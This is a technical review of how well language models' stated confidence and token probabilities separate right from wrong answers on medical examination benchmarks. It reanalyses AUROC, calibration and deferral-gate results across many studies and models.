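|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verbalized | 616 | 29 | 4.6% | 384 | 81 |
| GPT-4o, token | 717 | 14 | 2.0% | 283 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5, verbalized | 934 | 363 | 38.9% | 66 | 36 |
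| GPT-3.5, token | 544 | 148 | 27.1% | 456 | 251 |

Deferring cases at random would catch about the same share of the errors as the share of cases deferred, so a useful gate must catch a much larger share. A gate based on GPT-4o's verbalized confidence does this, catching 74% of the errors by deferring 38% of the cases, although about four in five of the deferred answers were right. A gate based on the model's token probability catches 87% of the errors by deferring 28% of the cases, which leaves the clinician about 100 fewer cases to read and lets through half as many errors.

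Gating GPT-3.5's answers by verbalized confidence catches 9% of the errors by deferring 7% of the cases, which is barely better than chance. The gate lowers the error rate only from 39.9% across all answers to 38.9% among accepted ones. A stricter threshold cannot help, because the gate already accepts only answers with a stated confidence above 98, which means 100 for a model that states multiples of 5. Gemma 2-27b's gate defers too many correct answers. It accepts only 17% of them, and 23% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

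These counts make the gates look better than they are, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold on the same questions they used to evaluate it. Their criterion, Youden's J, also doesn't account for how much harm an error would do. If accuracy rises with confidence, the criterion accepts every confidence level at which the model is right more often than its own average. For GPT-3.5 that means any level with an accuracy above 60%, which is a lower standard than a hospital would choose.

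### Gastroenterology and nursing examinations

*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 models on 300 questions from a self-assessment examination of the American College of Gastroenterology. The examination is behind a paywall, so models are less likely to have seen its questions in training. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The highest AUROC was 0.626, for OpenAI's o1-mini. GPT-4o scored 0.604, and several small models scored below 0.5.

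The researchers also used the share of human test-takers who answered each question correctly as a measure of its difficulty. They plotted accuracy and confidence against this measure for six models, the three with the best Brier scores and the three with the worst. Accuracy fell as the questions became harder, but confidence stayed about the same, so a confidence threshold is unlikely to single out the hard questions.

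Some of the Brier scores look respectable. However, a model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its own accuracy $a$ would have a Brier score of

$$a(1-a)^2+(1-a)a^2=a(1-a)$$

and an AUROC of 0.5. The best score in the study was 0.157, for o1-preview, which answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. A constant confidence of 81.6% would have scored 0.150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both right 74% of the time, scored 0.207 and 0.208, whereas a constant would have scored 0.192. The three models thus owe their good scores to their accuracy, and their stated confidence made the scores slightly worse.

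The prompt may have contributed to the poor results. Naderi and colleagues selected it for accuracy, and they suspect that its instruction to imitate an expert encouraged overconfidence. They also capped reply length, so some models, especially reasoning models, ran out of tokens before giving a confidence score.

A low confidence threshold did little to separate right answers from wrong ones on questions from the Chinese nursing licensure examination. Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, gave 237 questions to four systems, asked for confidence from 1 to 10, and defined 8 or more as high. Most wrong answers had high confidence, as did nearly all right ones. Sider Fusion (a browser assistant that chooses among several models) gave high confidence to 76 of 86 wrong answers and 146 of 151 right ones; GPT-4o to 67 of 71 and 165 of 166; Gemini 2.0 Pro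 to 30 of 32 and 204 of 205; and DeepSeek V3 to 33 of 35 and 199 of 202.

The four systems gave 948 answers in total, of which 224 were wrong. A gate at 8 would accept 920 answers, including 206 errors, and defer 28, including 18 errors. The error rate would fall from 23.6% for all answers to 22.4% for accepted answers. In three of the four systems, confidence differed by a statistically significant amount between right and wrong answers. Significance means only that a difference this large would be unlikely if confidence were unrelated to correctness, and the difference can still be too small to use.

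DeepSeek V3 was the exception, with no significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of fewer misjudgments of confidence. It is better read as a weakness, since a deferral gate can work only if confidence differs between the two.

### GPT-5 and later models

Several newer examination studies include GPT-5. Most report correlations or significance tests instead of AUROC, but the AUROC can sometimes be calculated from their data. *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* (Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues, 2026) lists each model's answers to 120 questions from the Polish specialty examination in gastroenterology, along with its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. These data give an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT-5 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. The examiners later annulled two of the questions, and these figures count the answers to both as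 wrong. Excluding them raises GPT-5's AUROC to 0.69.

GPT-5 stated a confidence of 9 or 10 for 107 of its answers, 10 of which were wrong. A gate at 9 would defer the other 13 answers, 6 of which were wrong, and reduce the error rate among accepted answers from 13.3% to 9.3%. The strictest gate accepts only answers at 10, which leaves 63 answers with 5 errors. That error rate of 7.9% is the lowest that any threshold on this scale achieves.

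Two other studies report the Mann–Whitney statistic $U$, from which AUROC can be calculated. *Assessment of the Ability of the ChatGPT-5 Model* reports $U=950$ for 91 right and 28 wrong answers on an endocrinology examination. This is the smaller of the two possible $U$ values, and right answers had higher confidence, so the AUROC is $1-950/(91\times28)=0.63$. The same calculation gives 0.58 for *Comparison of GPT-5 Responses With the Official Results*, which covers child and adolescent psychiatry.

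In the psychiatry paper, the model rated its confidence in its answers from 1 to 5. The paper suggests that confidence could serve as a measure of accuracy, because the ratings differed significantly between right and wrong answers. But the model rated its first six wrong answers 5.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The last column is the approximate standard error of an AUROC when confidence is unrelated to correctness, calculated with the formula given earlier.

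| Examination | Model | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC, verbalized | Standard error at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-4o | 2,522 | 89% | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Gastroenterology, US | GPT-4o | 300 | 74% | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Gastroenterology, Poland | GPT-4o | 120 | 85% | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Gastroenterology, Poland | GPT-5 | 120 | 87% | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Endocrinology | GPT-5 | 119 | 76% | 0.63 | 0.06 |
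| Child psychiatry, Poland | GPT-5 | 120 | 81% | 0.58 | 0.07 |

Results from the small examinations are too imprecise to rank the two models, but none suggests an AUROC much above 0.7. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found slightly negative correlations between confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, though none differed significantly from zero.

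It is harder to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in the newest models, because they make so few errors. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, found that GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.86% of 1,273 MedQA questions correctly, which leaves 40 errors. They did not ask the model for a confidence number.

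Smaller question sets can produce too few errors to estimate AUROC. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports no AUROC for GPT-6 Luna on rheumatology examination questions in Spanish and English because the model made fewer than five errors in each language. A threshold of 0.90 on the model's option probabilities would have deferred 37 answers in Spanish, 3 of them wrong, and 45 in English, 4 of them wrong. It would have caught nearly every error, but it would also have deferred more than ten correct answers for each wrong one.

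### Calibration in twenty specialties

Boie and colleagues tested more recent models than Bentegeac's group did and compared 20 specialties, using 100 MedMCQA questions from each. They measured calibration but not discrimination. The accuracy and ECE values below are averages over the specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
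| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated.

The differences between specialties were larger than those between models. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for Skin to 0.141 for Social and Preventive Medicine. Skin also had the highest accuracy and Social and Preventive Medicine the lowest. Models that stated similar confidence in every specialty but made more errors in some would be expected to produce this pattern. Boie and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as more dermatology in the training data and more debatable answer keys in preventive medicine. They tested none of these and did not control for question difficulty.

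Part of each ECE is also due to chance, because 100 questions are few. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right 90% of the time and its answers fall evenly into three bins of about 33. Its expected ECE is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{33}}\approx0.04$$

Averaging over six models does not remove this amount, because ECE counts every gap as positive. The ECE for Skin is therefore about as low as a sample of this size can produce, even with perfect calibration. The ECE for Social and Preventive Medicine is well above that level. If the models are as confident in preventive medicine as in other specialties, a single threshold for all specialties would let through more errors there than in dermatology.

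Boie and colleagues incorrectly equate an ECE of 0.10 with confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. A model that gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 90% of the time also has an ECE of 0.10, but it is underconfident.

### Why a low ECE does not mean a working gate

The study's ECE values cannot show whether a gate would work on any of the six models. GPT-5's ECE was 0.063. GPT-4 had almost the same ECE, 0.064, on school mathematics, but it stated 100% confidence for every answer, so a gate could not have separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

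A model can also have high ECE and still discriminate well. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 1,552 questions from the examination that allocates specialty training posts in Spain. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, not as a number stated by the model. Average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.99 while accuracy was 62% to 76%, so ECE was between 0.21 and 0.29, higher than for any model in the table above. Yet AUROC was 0.76 for the smallest model and 0.80 for the other three, higher than any reported for verbalized confidence on the examinations described here.

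Two of the four models, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, differ only in MedGemma's additional medical training. MedGemma was less confident and its ECE was 0.026 lower, but it was also 2.3 percentage points less accurate. The two models' AUROCs differed by only 0.002. A hospital that compared them on calibration alone would choose the less accurate model without getting a better signal for when to defer.

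*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports a similar conflict for questions about medical images. The probability of the answer label was among the best signals for separating right answers from wrong ones in 11 of 12 models, but in several of them it was also among the worst calibrated. The paper recommends choosing a signal by its discrimination when it will control a gate, and by its calibration when clinicians will see the number.

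Calibration matters when a confidence threshold fixed in advance determines which answers to accept. Freyer and colleagues tested 13 decision models, which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of written text. The AUROC of these probabilities on MedQA ranged from 0.766 to 0.901. At a threshold of 0.90 for every model, the error rate among accepted answers ranged from 1.7% (15 of 877) to 12.8% (96 of 752).

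Two of the models, JEV and Solar Decide, had almost the same average probability above that threshold, about 0.98, but JEV's accepted answers were right 98.3% of the time and Solar Decide's 89.2%. A threshold that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, and a designer can find this out only by checking accepted answers against the correct ones. The probability can also change when a user repeats the question. JEV gave its chosen answer exactly the same probability in all three runs for only 45% of the questions. The average change was only about 0.015, but that would be enough to move a case at 0.89 across the threshold.

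### Costs and reasons

The Spanish examination also shows that a signal with good discrimination can be worthless if errors are cheap. A right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is therefore worth

$$3p-(1-p)=4p-1$$

points on average, so a candidate should leave a question blank only when $p$ is below 25%. Even the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence were right 30% to 45% of the time, depending on the model. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues estimated $p$ for each confidence level from a model's other examinations and applied the rule. It never recommended a blank for any of the four models in any of the eight years. Where a wrong answer can harm a patient, Chow's rule puts the threshold much nearer to 1, and the same AUROC of 0.80 could save many errors.

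All of these studies count an answer as right when its letter matches the answer key. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also asked the models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and had another language model compare the reasons with physicians' commentaries. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of the correct answers included a clinically unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. Confidence was no lower for these answers, whether measured by the option probability or the stated number. No physician checked the grading, and the grading model made some mistakes that inflate these percentages. Still, accepting such an answer counts as a success in every AUROC reported here, even though a clinician who read the explanation would find an error in it.

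## What happens on specialist-level questions

The models could answer most of the examination questions in the previous section. MedXpertQA is much harder, so a gate has far more errors to catch. She and colleagues compared MedXpertQA with two easier benchmarks. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on the easier two, but no better than chance on MedXpertQA. The drop has several possible causes, and the evidence rules out only some of them.

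### A gate that decides when to search

The gate in this experiment controls retrieval instead of deferral to a clinician. Qwen2.5-32B first answers a question unaided. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely options, read from the first token of the answer. If the margin reaches the threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise the system searches 10,000 documents, adds the five closest to the prompt, and has the model answer again.

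The researchers ran 500 questions from each benchmark twice, once without retrieval and once with retrieval for every question.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain in points | Answers corrected / spoiled | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 | 23 / 17 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 | 11 / 13 | 0.891 |
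| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 | 66 / 13 | 0.506 |

The counts of corrected and spoiled answers do not quite match the accuracies. On MedQA, the counts give a net gain of 6 answers in 500, or 1.2 points, while the accuracies give a gain of 2.4 points. Both show the same direction of effect on all three benchmarks.

On the two easier benchmarks, the gate can tell which answers are probably wrong, but retrieval corrects few of them, so choosing well gains little. On MedXpertQA there are 11 points to gain, and the gate chooses almost at random. With an uninformative signal, a gate that retrieves for a share $r$ of the questions gets, on average, the same share of the gain:

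$$\text{accuracy}(r)\approx 14.8+11.2\,r$$

A threshold that sends a fifth of the questions to retrieval would reach about 17%. The system gets the whole gain only if it retrieves for every question. She and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the best one on MedXpertQA sent every question to retrieval.

This outcome is weaker evidence against the signal than it seems. Retrieval corrected 66 of the 426 wrong answers (15.5%) and spoiled 13 of the 74 right ones (17.6%). If these rates are the same at every confidence level, skipping retrieval pays only for answers whose probability $p$ of being right satisfies

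$$0.176\,p>0.155\,(1-p),$$

which means $p$ above about 47%. When only 15% of all answers are right, even a fairly good signal may not find a group that accurate. A perfect signal would gain just 13 answers, or 2.6 points, over always retrieving. The AUROC of 0.506 is therefore better evidence that the signal is empty than the failure of the gate is.

The results of a smaller test on 200 MedXpertQA questions are hard to reconcile with this one. Always retrieving scored 27.0%, retrieving at random scored 19.4%, and gates based on five signals scored between 17.5% and 19.0%. A gate with the best possible threshold can't do worse than always retrieving, because always retrieving is one of its options, so these thresholds must have been chosen in some other way.

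The size of the gain is also uncertain because the retrieved documents came from MedQA's training set, and MedXpertQA draws partly on the same licensing examination. Some of the documents may therefore resemble the test questions more closely than medical literature would.

### Which signal, and on how many questions

The three AUROCs in the table are for the margin, not verbalized confidence. She et al. tested Qwen2.5-32B's verbalized confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, only on the 200 MedXpertQA questions, where its AUROC was 0.391. On the same questions, the AUROC was also 0.391 for the margin, 0.394 for the probability of the chosen option, 0.390 for entropy, and 0.522 for agreement among five sampled answers.

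The paper calls the values below 0.5 "anti-predictive", but the support for this is weak. At 15% accuracy, 200 questions yield about 30 right answers and 170 wrong ones, so the standard error at chance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{201}{12\times30\times170}}\approx0.057$$

An AUROC of 0.391 is 1.9 standard errors below 0.5. An uninformative signal would land at least that far from 0.5, in either direction, about 6% of the time. For verbalized confidence, ties on the five-point scale make the true standard error somewhat smaller, so the evidence of a difference from 0.5 is slightly stronger. The three token signals all come from the same option probabilities, so they do not count as three separate findings.

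On the larger sample of 500 questions, the margin instead scored slightly above the chance level of 0.5, at 0.506 with a standard error of about 0.036. A third part of the paper compares token signals across the benchmarks and reports a margin score of 0.45 on MedXpertQA and 0.83, rather than 0.891, on MMLU-Pro. All three MedXpertQA values are compatible with an uninformative signal, and none suggests a useful one. They do not justify reversing the gate to defer the highest-confidence answers.

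The researchers also collected verbalized confidence from five larger models, and its AUROC on MedXpertQA was below 0.55 for four of them. A later section compares the five models.

### Why the corrections could not help

The paper describes the failure as poor calibration and tries to correct it, although AUROC measures discrimination rather than calibration. It gives the number of corrections as five, but its results list only four, plus the unchanged margin.

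| Signal | MedQA | MMLU-Pro, medical part | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, unchanged | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |
| Margin, reversed | 0.219 | 0.109 | 0.494 |
| Stretched ranks | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |
| Weighted by resemblance to MedQA | 0.781 | 0.160 | 0.503 |
| Combination | 0.781 | 0.892 | 0.507 |

Reversing the margin turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$, which helps only if $A$ is well below 0.5. The stretched ranks replace each margin with its rank among all the margins, then push the ranks towards the ends of the scale. This keeps the answers in the same order, so by Shen's result the AUROC cannot change.

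For the weighted version, the researchers trained a classifier to tell MedQA questions from those of the other benchmark. A question that the classifier assigns to MedQA with probability $q$ gets the weight $q/(1-q)$, on the assumption that confidence is more reliable for questions resembling MedQA. The weights add new information, so they can change the order of the answers. But a question's resemblance to MedQA does not show whether the model will answer it correctly, and on MMLU-Pro the weighting inverted a good signal. The combined version uses the weights, the reversed margin and the stretched ranks.

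Such repairs fail whenever right and wrong answers have the same distribution of confidence $c$. Any quantity $g(c)$ calculated from the confidence alone then also has the same distribution in both groups, so its AUROC is 0.5. Separating the answers requires information other than the confidence score.

An AUROC near 0.5 does not prove that right and wrong answers have the same distribution of confidence scores. If every right answer had a confidence of 80 and the wrong ones were split evenly between 70 and 90, the AUROC would be 0.5, yet a rule that accepted only answers at 80 would accept every right answer and no wrong ones. None of the four corrections tests for such a pattern. She et al. conclude that the signal is absent rather than miscalibrated. That is the most likely reading, but confirming it would require plotting accuracy at each level of the margin.

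### Low accuracy and lucky guesses

The simplest explanation for the drop is Qwen2.5-32B's low accuracy on MedXpertQA, though low accuracy does not necessarily force AUROC to 0.5. Kumaran tested four models on a general-knowledge set with four options per question and on MMLU-Pro (all subjects), which has up to ten. The models answered without reasoning. Each cell below gives the general-knowledge value first and the MMLU-Pro value second.

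| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, token | AUROC, ten phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.8% → 29.2% | 0.623 → 0.671 | 0.560 → 0.597 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% → 49.4% | 0.660 → 0.800 | 0.533 → 0.637 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% → 31.6% | 0.742 → 0.728 | 0.587 → 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65.1% → 43.5% | 0.734 → 0.714 | 0.557 → 0.645 |

On the harder set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by half, but the AUROC of its token probability hardly changed. For all four models, verbalized confidence, given as one of ten phrases, separated right from wrong answers slightly better on the harder set than on the easier one. In the rare-disease cases described in a later section, AUROC was high although the models got very few answers right.

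Accuracy close to the guessing rate is a different matter, because no confidence signal can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, where each guess is right with probability $g$. Its accuracy is $a=k+(1-k)g$. If it gives high confidence to everything it knows and the same low confidence to every guess, the right answers it knows beat all the wrong ones and the lucky guesses tie with them. The best AUROC it can reach is

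$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{k}{a}\right)$$

For Qwen2.5-32B on MedXpertQA, accuracy is $a=0.148$ and the chance rate is $g=0.1$, which gives $k\approx0.053$. The model would answer about 27 of the 500 questions correctly from knowledge and another 47 by guessing, and its AUROC could not exceed 0.68. For Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro, the limit would be 0.87, assuming every question has ten options.

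Guessing could therefore account for part of the fall from 0.781, but the measured 0.506 is still far below the limit of 0.68. That limit is rough because models do not guess evenly. A model that tends to pick plausible wrong options would have fewer lucky guesses among its right answers, which would raise the limit.

### Options, reasoning and familiarity

She and colleagues suggest that ten options let the model concentrate its probability on plausible but wrong choices. Kumaran's results show that having many options does not have this effect by itself. Warner and colleagues note that the wrong options in MMLU-Pro are also meant to be plausible. The margin still did better on MMLU-Pro's medical questions than on MedQA's.

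However, the options in MedXpertQA may be more misleading. Zuo and colleagues replaced wrong options that few human test-takers had chosen with new ones meant to challenge medical experts. Comparing confidence on the same questions before and after this change would show how much the options matter, but nobody has done this yet.

Another possible explanation is that the model had no chance to reason. The margin comes from the first token, so Qwen2.5-32B had to choose a letter immediately on questions designed to require several steps. Kumaran's four models also answered immediately and still had token AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80 on MMLU-Pro, so the lack of reasoning alone does not explain the drop.

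Adding reasoning does not reliably restore the signal either. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested small image-reading models that wrote out their reasoning, then answered, then stated their confidence. On the image questions of MedXpertQA, five methods of obtaining confidence from MedGemma-4B had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.51. One of these used a fine-tuned version that reached 0.926 on an easier set. But without fine-tuning, the model answered only 23.8% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. At that accuracy, the formula above limits the AUROC to about 0.60, so the low AUROCs reflect how much the model was guessing more than the effect of reasoning.

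Kumaran's tests of reasoning models included a hard set of graduate-level questions not specific to medicine. On these questions, Gemini 3 Flash's token probability had an AUROC of about 0.52 when 95% of the reasoning was complete and 0.58 at the end. He suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning and that the answer token captures only a small part of it. The token signal on expert questions can therefore also be weak outside MedXpertQA and in models that reason before answering.

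She and colleagues also propose that confidence reflects familiarity with general medical knowledge, which has little to do with the expert reasoning these questions require. For example, a model might express high confidence on a question about a rare vasculitis only because every term in it is familiar. The idea is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. A test would need hard questions on familiar topics and easy questions on unfamiliar ones.

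Either familiarity or difficulty could explain one result. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the average confidence of several small models correlated at 0.50 with the difficulty of 524 questions, but the individual models had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.68. The models' confidence carried some information about the question but little about whether a particular answer was right.

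### How easy questions can flatter a signal

A signal that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones can have a good AUROC on a mixture of the two. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, 90 of them correctly, and 100 hard ones, 20 of them correctly. It states a confidence of 95 or 85 on easy questions and 85 or 75 on hard ones, and within each group the stated confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

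| Stated confidence | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Hard, right | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | 45 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Among the easy questions the AUROC is 0.5, and among the hard ones it is also 0.5. For all 200 together there are 110 right and 90 wrong answers, which make 9,900 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6,025 of them and ties in 3,100, so the AUROC is

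$$\frac{6025+\tfrac12\times3100}{9900}\approx0.77$$

This is close to the margin's 0.781 on MedQA. A gate at 85 accepts 150 answers and reduces the error rate from 45% to 33%. But half of the hard questions pass, and 40 of those 50 answers are wrong, the same 80% error rate as with no gate.

The signal in this example is still useful when both kinds of question arrive in the same proportions. But a hospital could measure an AUROC of 0.77 across all its departments and find the signal worthless in a clinic that sees only hard cases.

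MedXpertQA may exclude most easy questions. Zuo et al. filtered 26,675 text questions down to 2,612, partly by removing those that a basic model got right every time. A model would tend to be both confident and correct on such questions. If other models also find them easy, removing them lowers the AUROC without any change in the models' confidence. She et al. do not divide their MedQA results by difficulty. If the margin were also near chance on the hardest MedQA questions, this filtering would explain much of the drop.

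Research outside medicine supports the idea that confidence signals partly measure how hard a question is, even when the model answers it correctly. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 problems from each of two mathematics collections and defined a problem's difficulty for one model as the share of the other models that failed it. Among problems a model had answered correctly, how much its answers changed when the problem was reworded had an average correlation of 0.49 with difficulty, while the correlation for token entropy was only 0.14.

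Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, collected many answers to each question from five models on mathematics and science tests. They calculated certainty from token probabilities, then measured how well it identified the questions a model usually gets right and how well it picked out the right answers to a single question. Certainty was better at identifying those questions than at picking out right answers, for every model and every way of calculating it. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was near chance at picking out right answers to a single question.

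A gate normally receives one answer per question, so it can use the question's difficulty to help decide whether to defer. Difficulty is less informative when it varies less between questions. Neither study reports comparable results for verbalized confidence on specialist-level medical questions, so applying their findings to MedXpertQA is an inference.

### Results divided by subject or class

Computing AUROC within groups shows whether a good overall value comes from differences between the groups. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) did this for images of bowel tissue, grouped by the tissue class the model had named. Gemma 3's verbalized confidence had an overall AUROC of 0.70, and the value stayed high within each class, so the confidence reflected more than differences in difficulty between classes. The paper still concludes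 that this signal is far too weak to use on its own.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected verbalized confidence from 33 models on 1,500 questions in six subject groups, drawn from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Applied and professional subjects had the lowest average accuracy, 82.8%, but the highest average AUROC, 0.750. Formal reasoning had the lowest AUROC, 0.655, followed by natural science at 0.662. Within models, accuracy and AUROC were practically unrelated across the groups, with a correlation of 0.01, so the results do not suggest that confidence is generally less informative on harder questions.

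All six groups are easy compared with MedXpertQA, so this result does not show what happens when a model gets 85% of its answers wrong. It does show that performance can vary widely between subjects: Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science. Cacioli warns that subject-by-subject results are unreliable for individual models, because many groups contain few errors and results calculated from two halves of the questions agreed poorly. The average ordering, with applied subjects first, was stable.

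Specialty questions are not necessarily hard for every model. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, GPT-6 Sol, set to medium reasoning, gave only one answer that disagreed with the key on the specialty examination. The examination was easy for that model, so even a gate that worked well on it would not have shown that the gate could work on questions as hard as those in MedXpertQA.

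## Whether more capable models give more useful confidence

A more capable model makes fewer errors, so a deferral gate has fewer to catch, but the model's confidence is not necessarily better at identifying the errors that remain. In comparisons that include weak models, more accurate models give somewhat more useful confidence. Among strong models, accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a model's confidence is.

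### Twelve models on clinical questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 655 licensing-exam questions from five specialties and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, 1,965 versions in all. For each version, the models divided 100% confidence among the four answer options.

The study's main result is a correlation of −0.40 between a model's accuracy and its average confidence when it was right. GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 63%, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B answered 46% correctly with an average of 76%. The weaker models were therefore more overconfident, but this correlation compares models with each other and doesn't show whether any of them was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

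The correlation is also less certain than its reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. That value appears to come from treating 60 combinations of model and specialty as independent, which they are not. Across the overall figures for the twelve models, the correlation is −0.43, and twelve unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of discrimination. If confidence is approximately normally distributed, with mean $m_1$ and standard deviation $s_1$ for right answers and $m_0$ and $s_0$ for wrong ones, then

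$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_0^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Stated confidence is clumped and bounded, so the last column of the table is only approximate.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence, right answers | Confidence, wrong answers | Rough AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5 | 67.4 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4 | 59.0 | 0.60 |
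| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7% | 68.9 | 67.3 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5 | 83.3 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5 | 53.6 | 0.57 |
| Llama OpenBio | 59.2% | 77.7 | 78.1 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2 | 85.6 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 58.6 | 56.5 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 50.6% | 85.5 | 83.0 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6 | 82.9 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 79.7 | 80.3 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.5 | 76.4 | 0.47 |

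These estimates do rise with accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.76 across the twelve models. This is better evidence of improvement than the headline result, but the improvement is small. As accuracy rises by 28 percentage points, AUROC rises from 0.47 to 0.60, which would still be a poor basis for deciding when to defer.

Omar and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and the confidence gap. They describe the two Qwen2 models' gaps as similarly small, at about two points each, but the larger model was more confident when it was right and the smaller one when it was wrong.

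The AUROCs that Bentegeac and colleagues measured also rose with accuracy, from 0.52 for GPT-3.5 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. In the study by Boie and colleagues, GPT-5 was better calibrated than its two smaller versions.

### Five large models with similar accuracy

The trend is much harder to see among strong models. She and colleagues collected verbalized confidence from five large models from Chinese developers, on 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table gives each model's accuracy without retrieval and its AUROC. The figure after ± is the standard error the AUROC would have if the signal were uninformative, calculated from the numbers of right and wrong answers.

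| Model | Parameters | MedQA accuracy | MedQA AUROC | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro AUROC | MedXpertQA accuracy | MedXpertQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 397B | 94.5% | 0.869 ± 0.09 | 93.5% | 0.649 ± 0.08 | 57.5% | 0.614 ± 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 96.0% | 0.542 ± 0.10 | 90.0% | 0.485 ± 0.07 | 41.0% | 0.408 ± 0.04 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1T | 91.0% | 0.461 ± 0.07 | 92.0% | 0.529 ± 0.08 | 30.5% | 0.493 ± 0.04 |
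| GLM-5.1 | 744B | 95.0% | 0.842 ± 0.09 | 93.0% | 0.627 ± 0.08 | 45.0% | 0.538 ± 0.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229B | 87.0% | 0.815 ± 0.06 | 88.0% | 0.674 ± 0.06 | 31.0% | 0.532 ± 0.04 |

GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have nearly equal accuracy on MedQA, 95% and 96%, but their AUROCs are 0.842 and 0.542. A hospital that chose between them on accuracy alone would pick DeepSeek, whose stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. GLM made only ten errors and DeepSeek eight, so the size of the 0.30 difference in AUROC is very uncertain. The difference is probably real, since it is about twice its standard error of 0.14.

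A model's discrimination can change between benchmarks even when its accuracy barely changes. Qwen3.7-Plus had an AUROC of 0.869 on MedQA but only 0.649 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy was just one percentage point lower. Chance could account for much of this difference in AUROC too, because the model made only 11 errors on one benchmark and 13 on the other.

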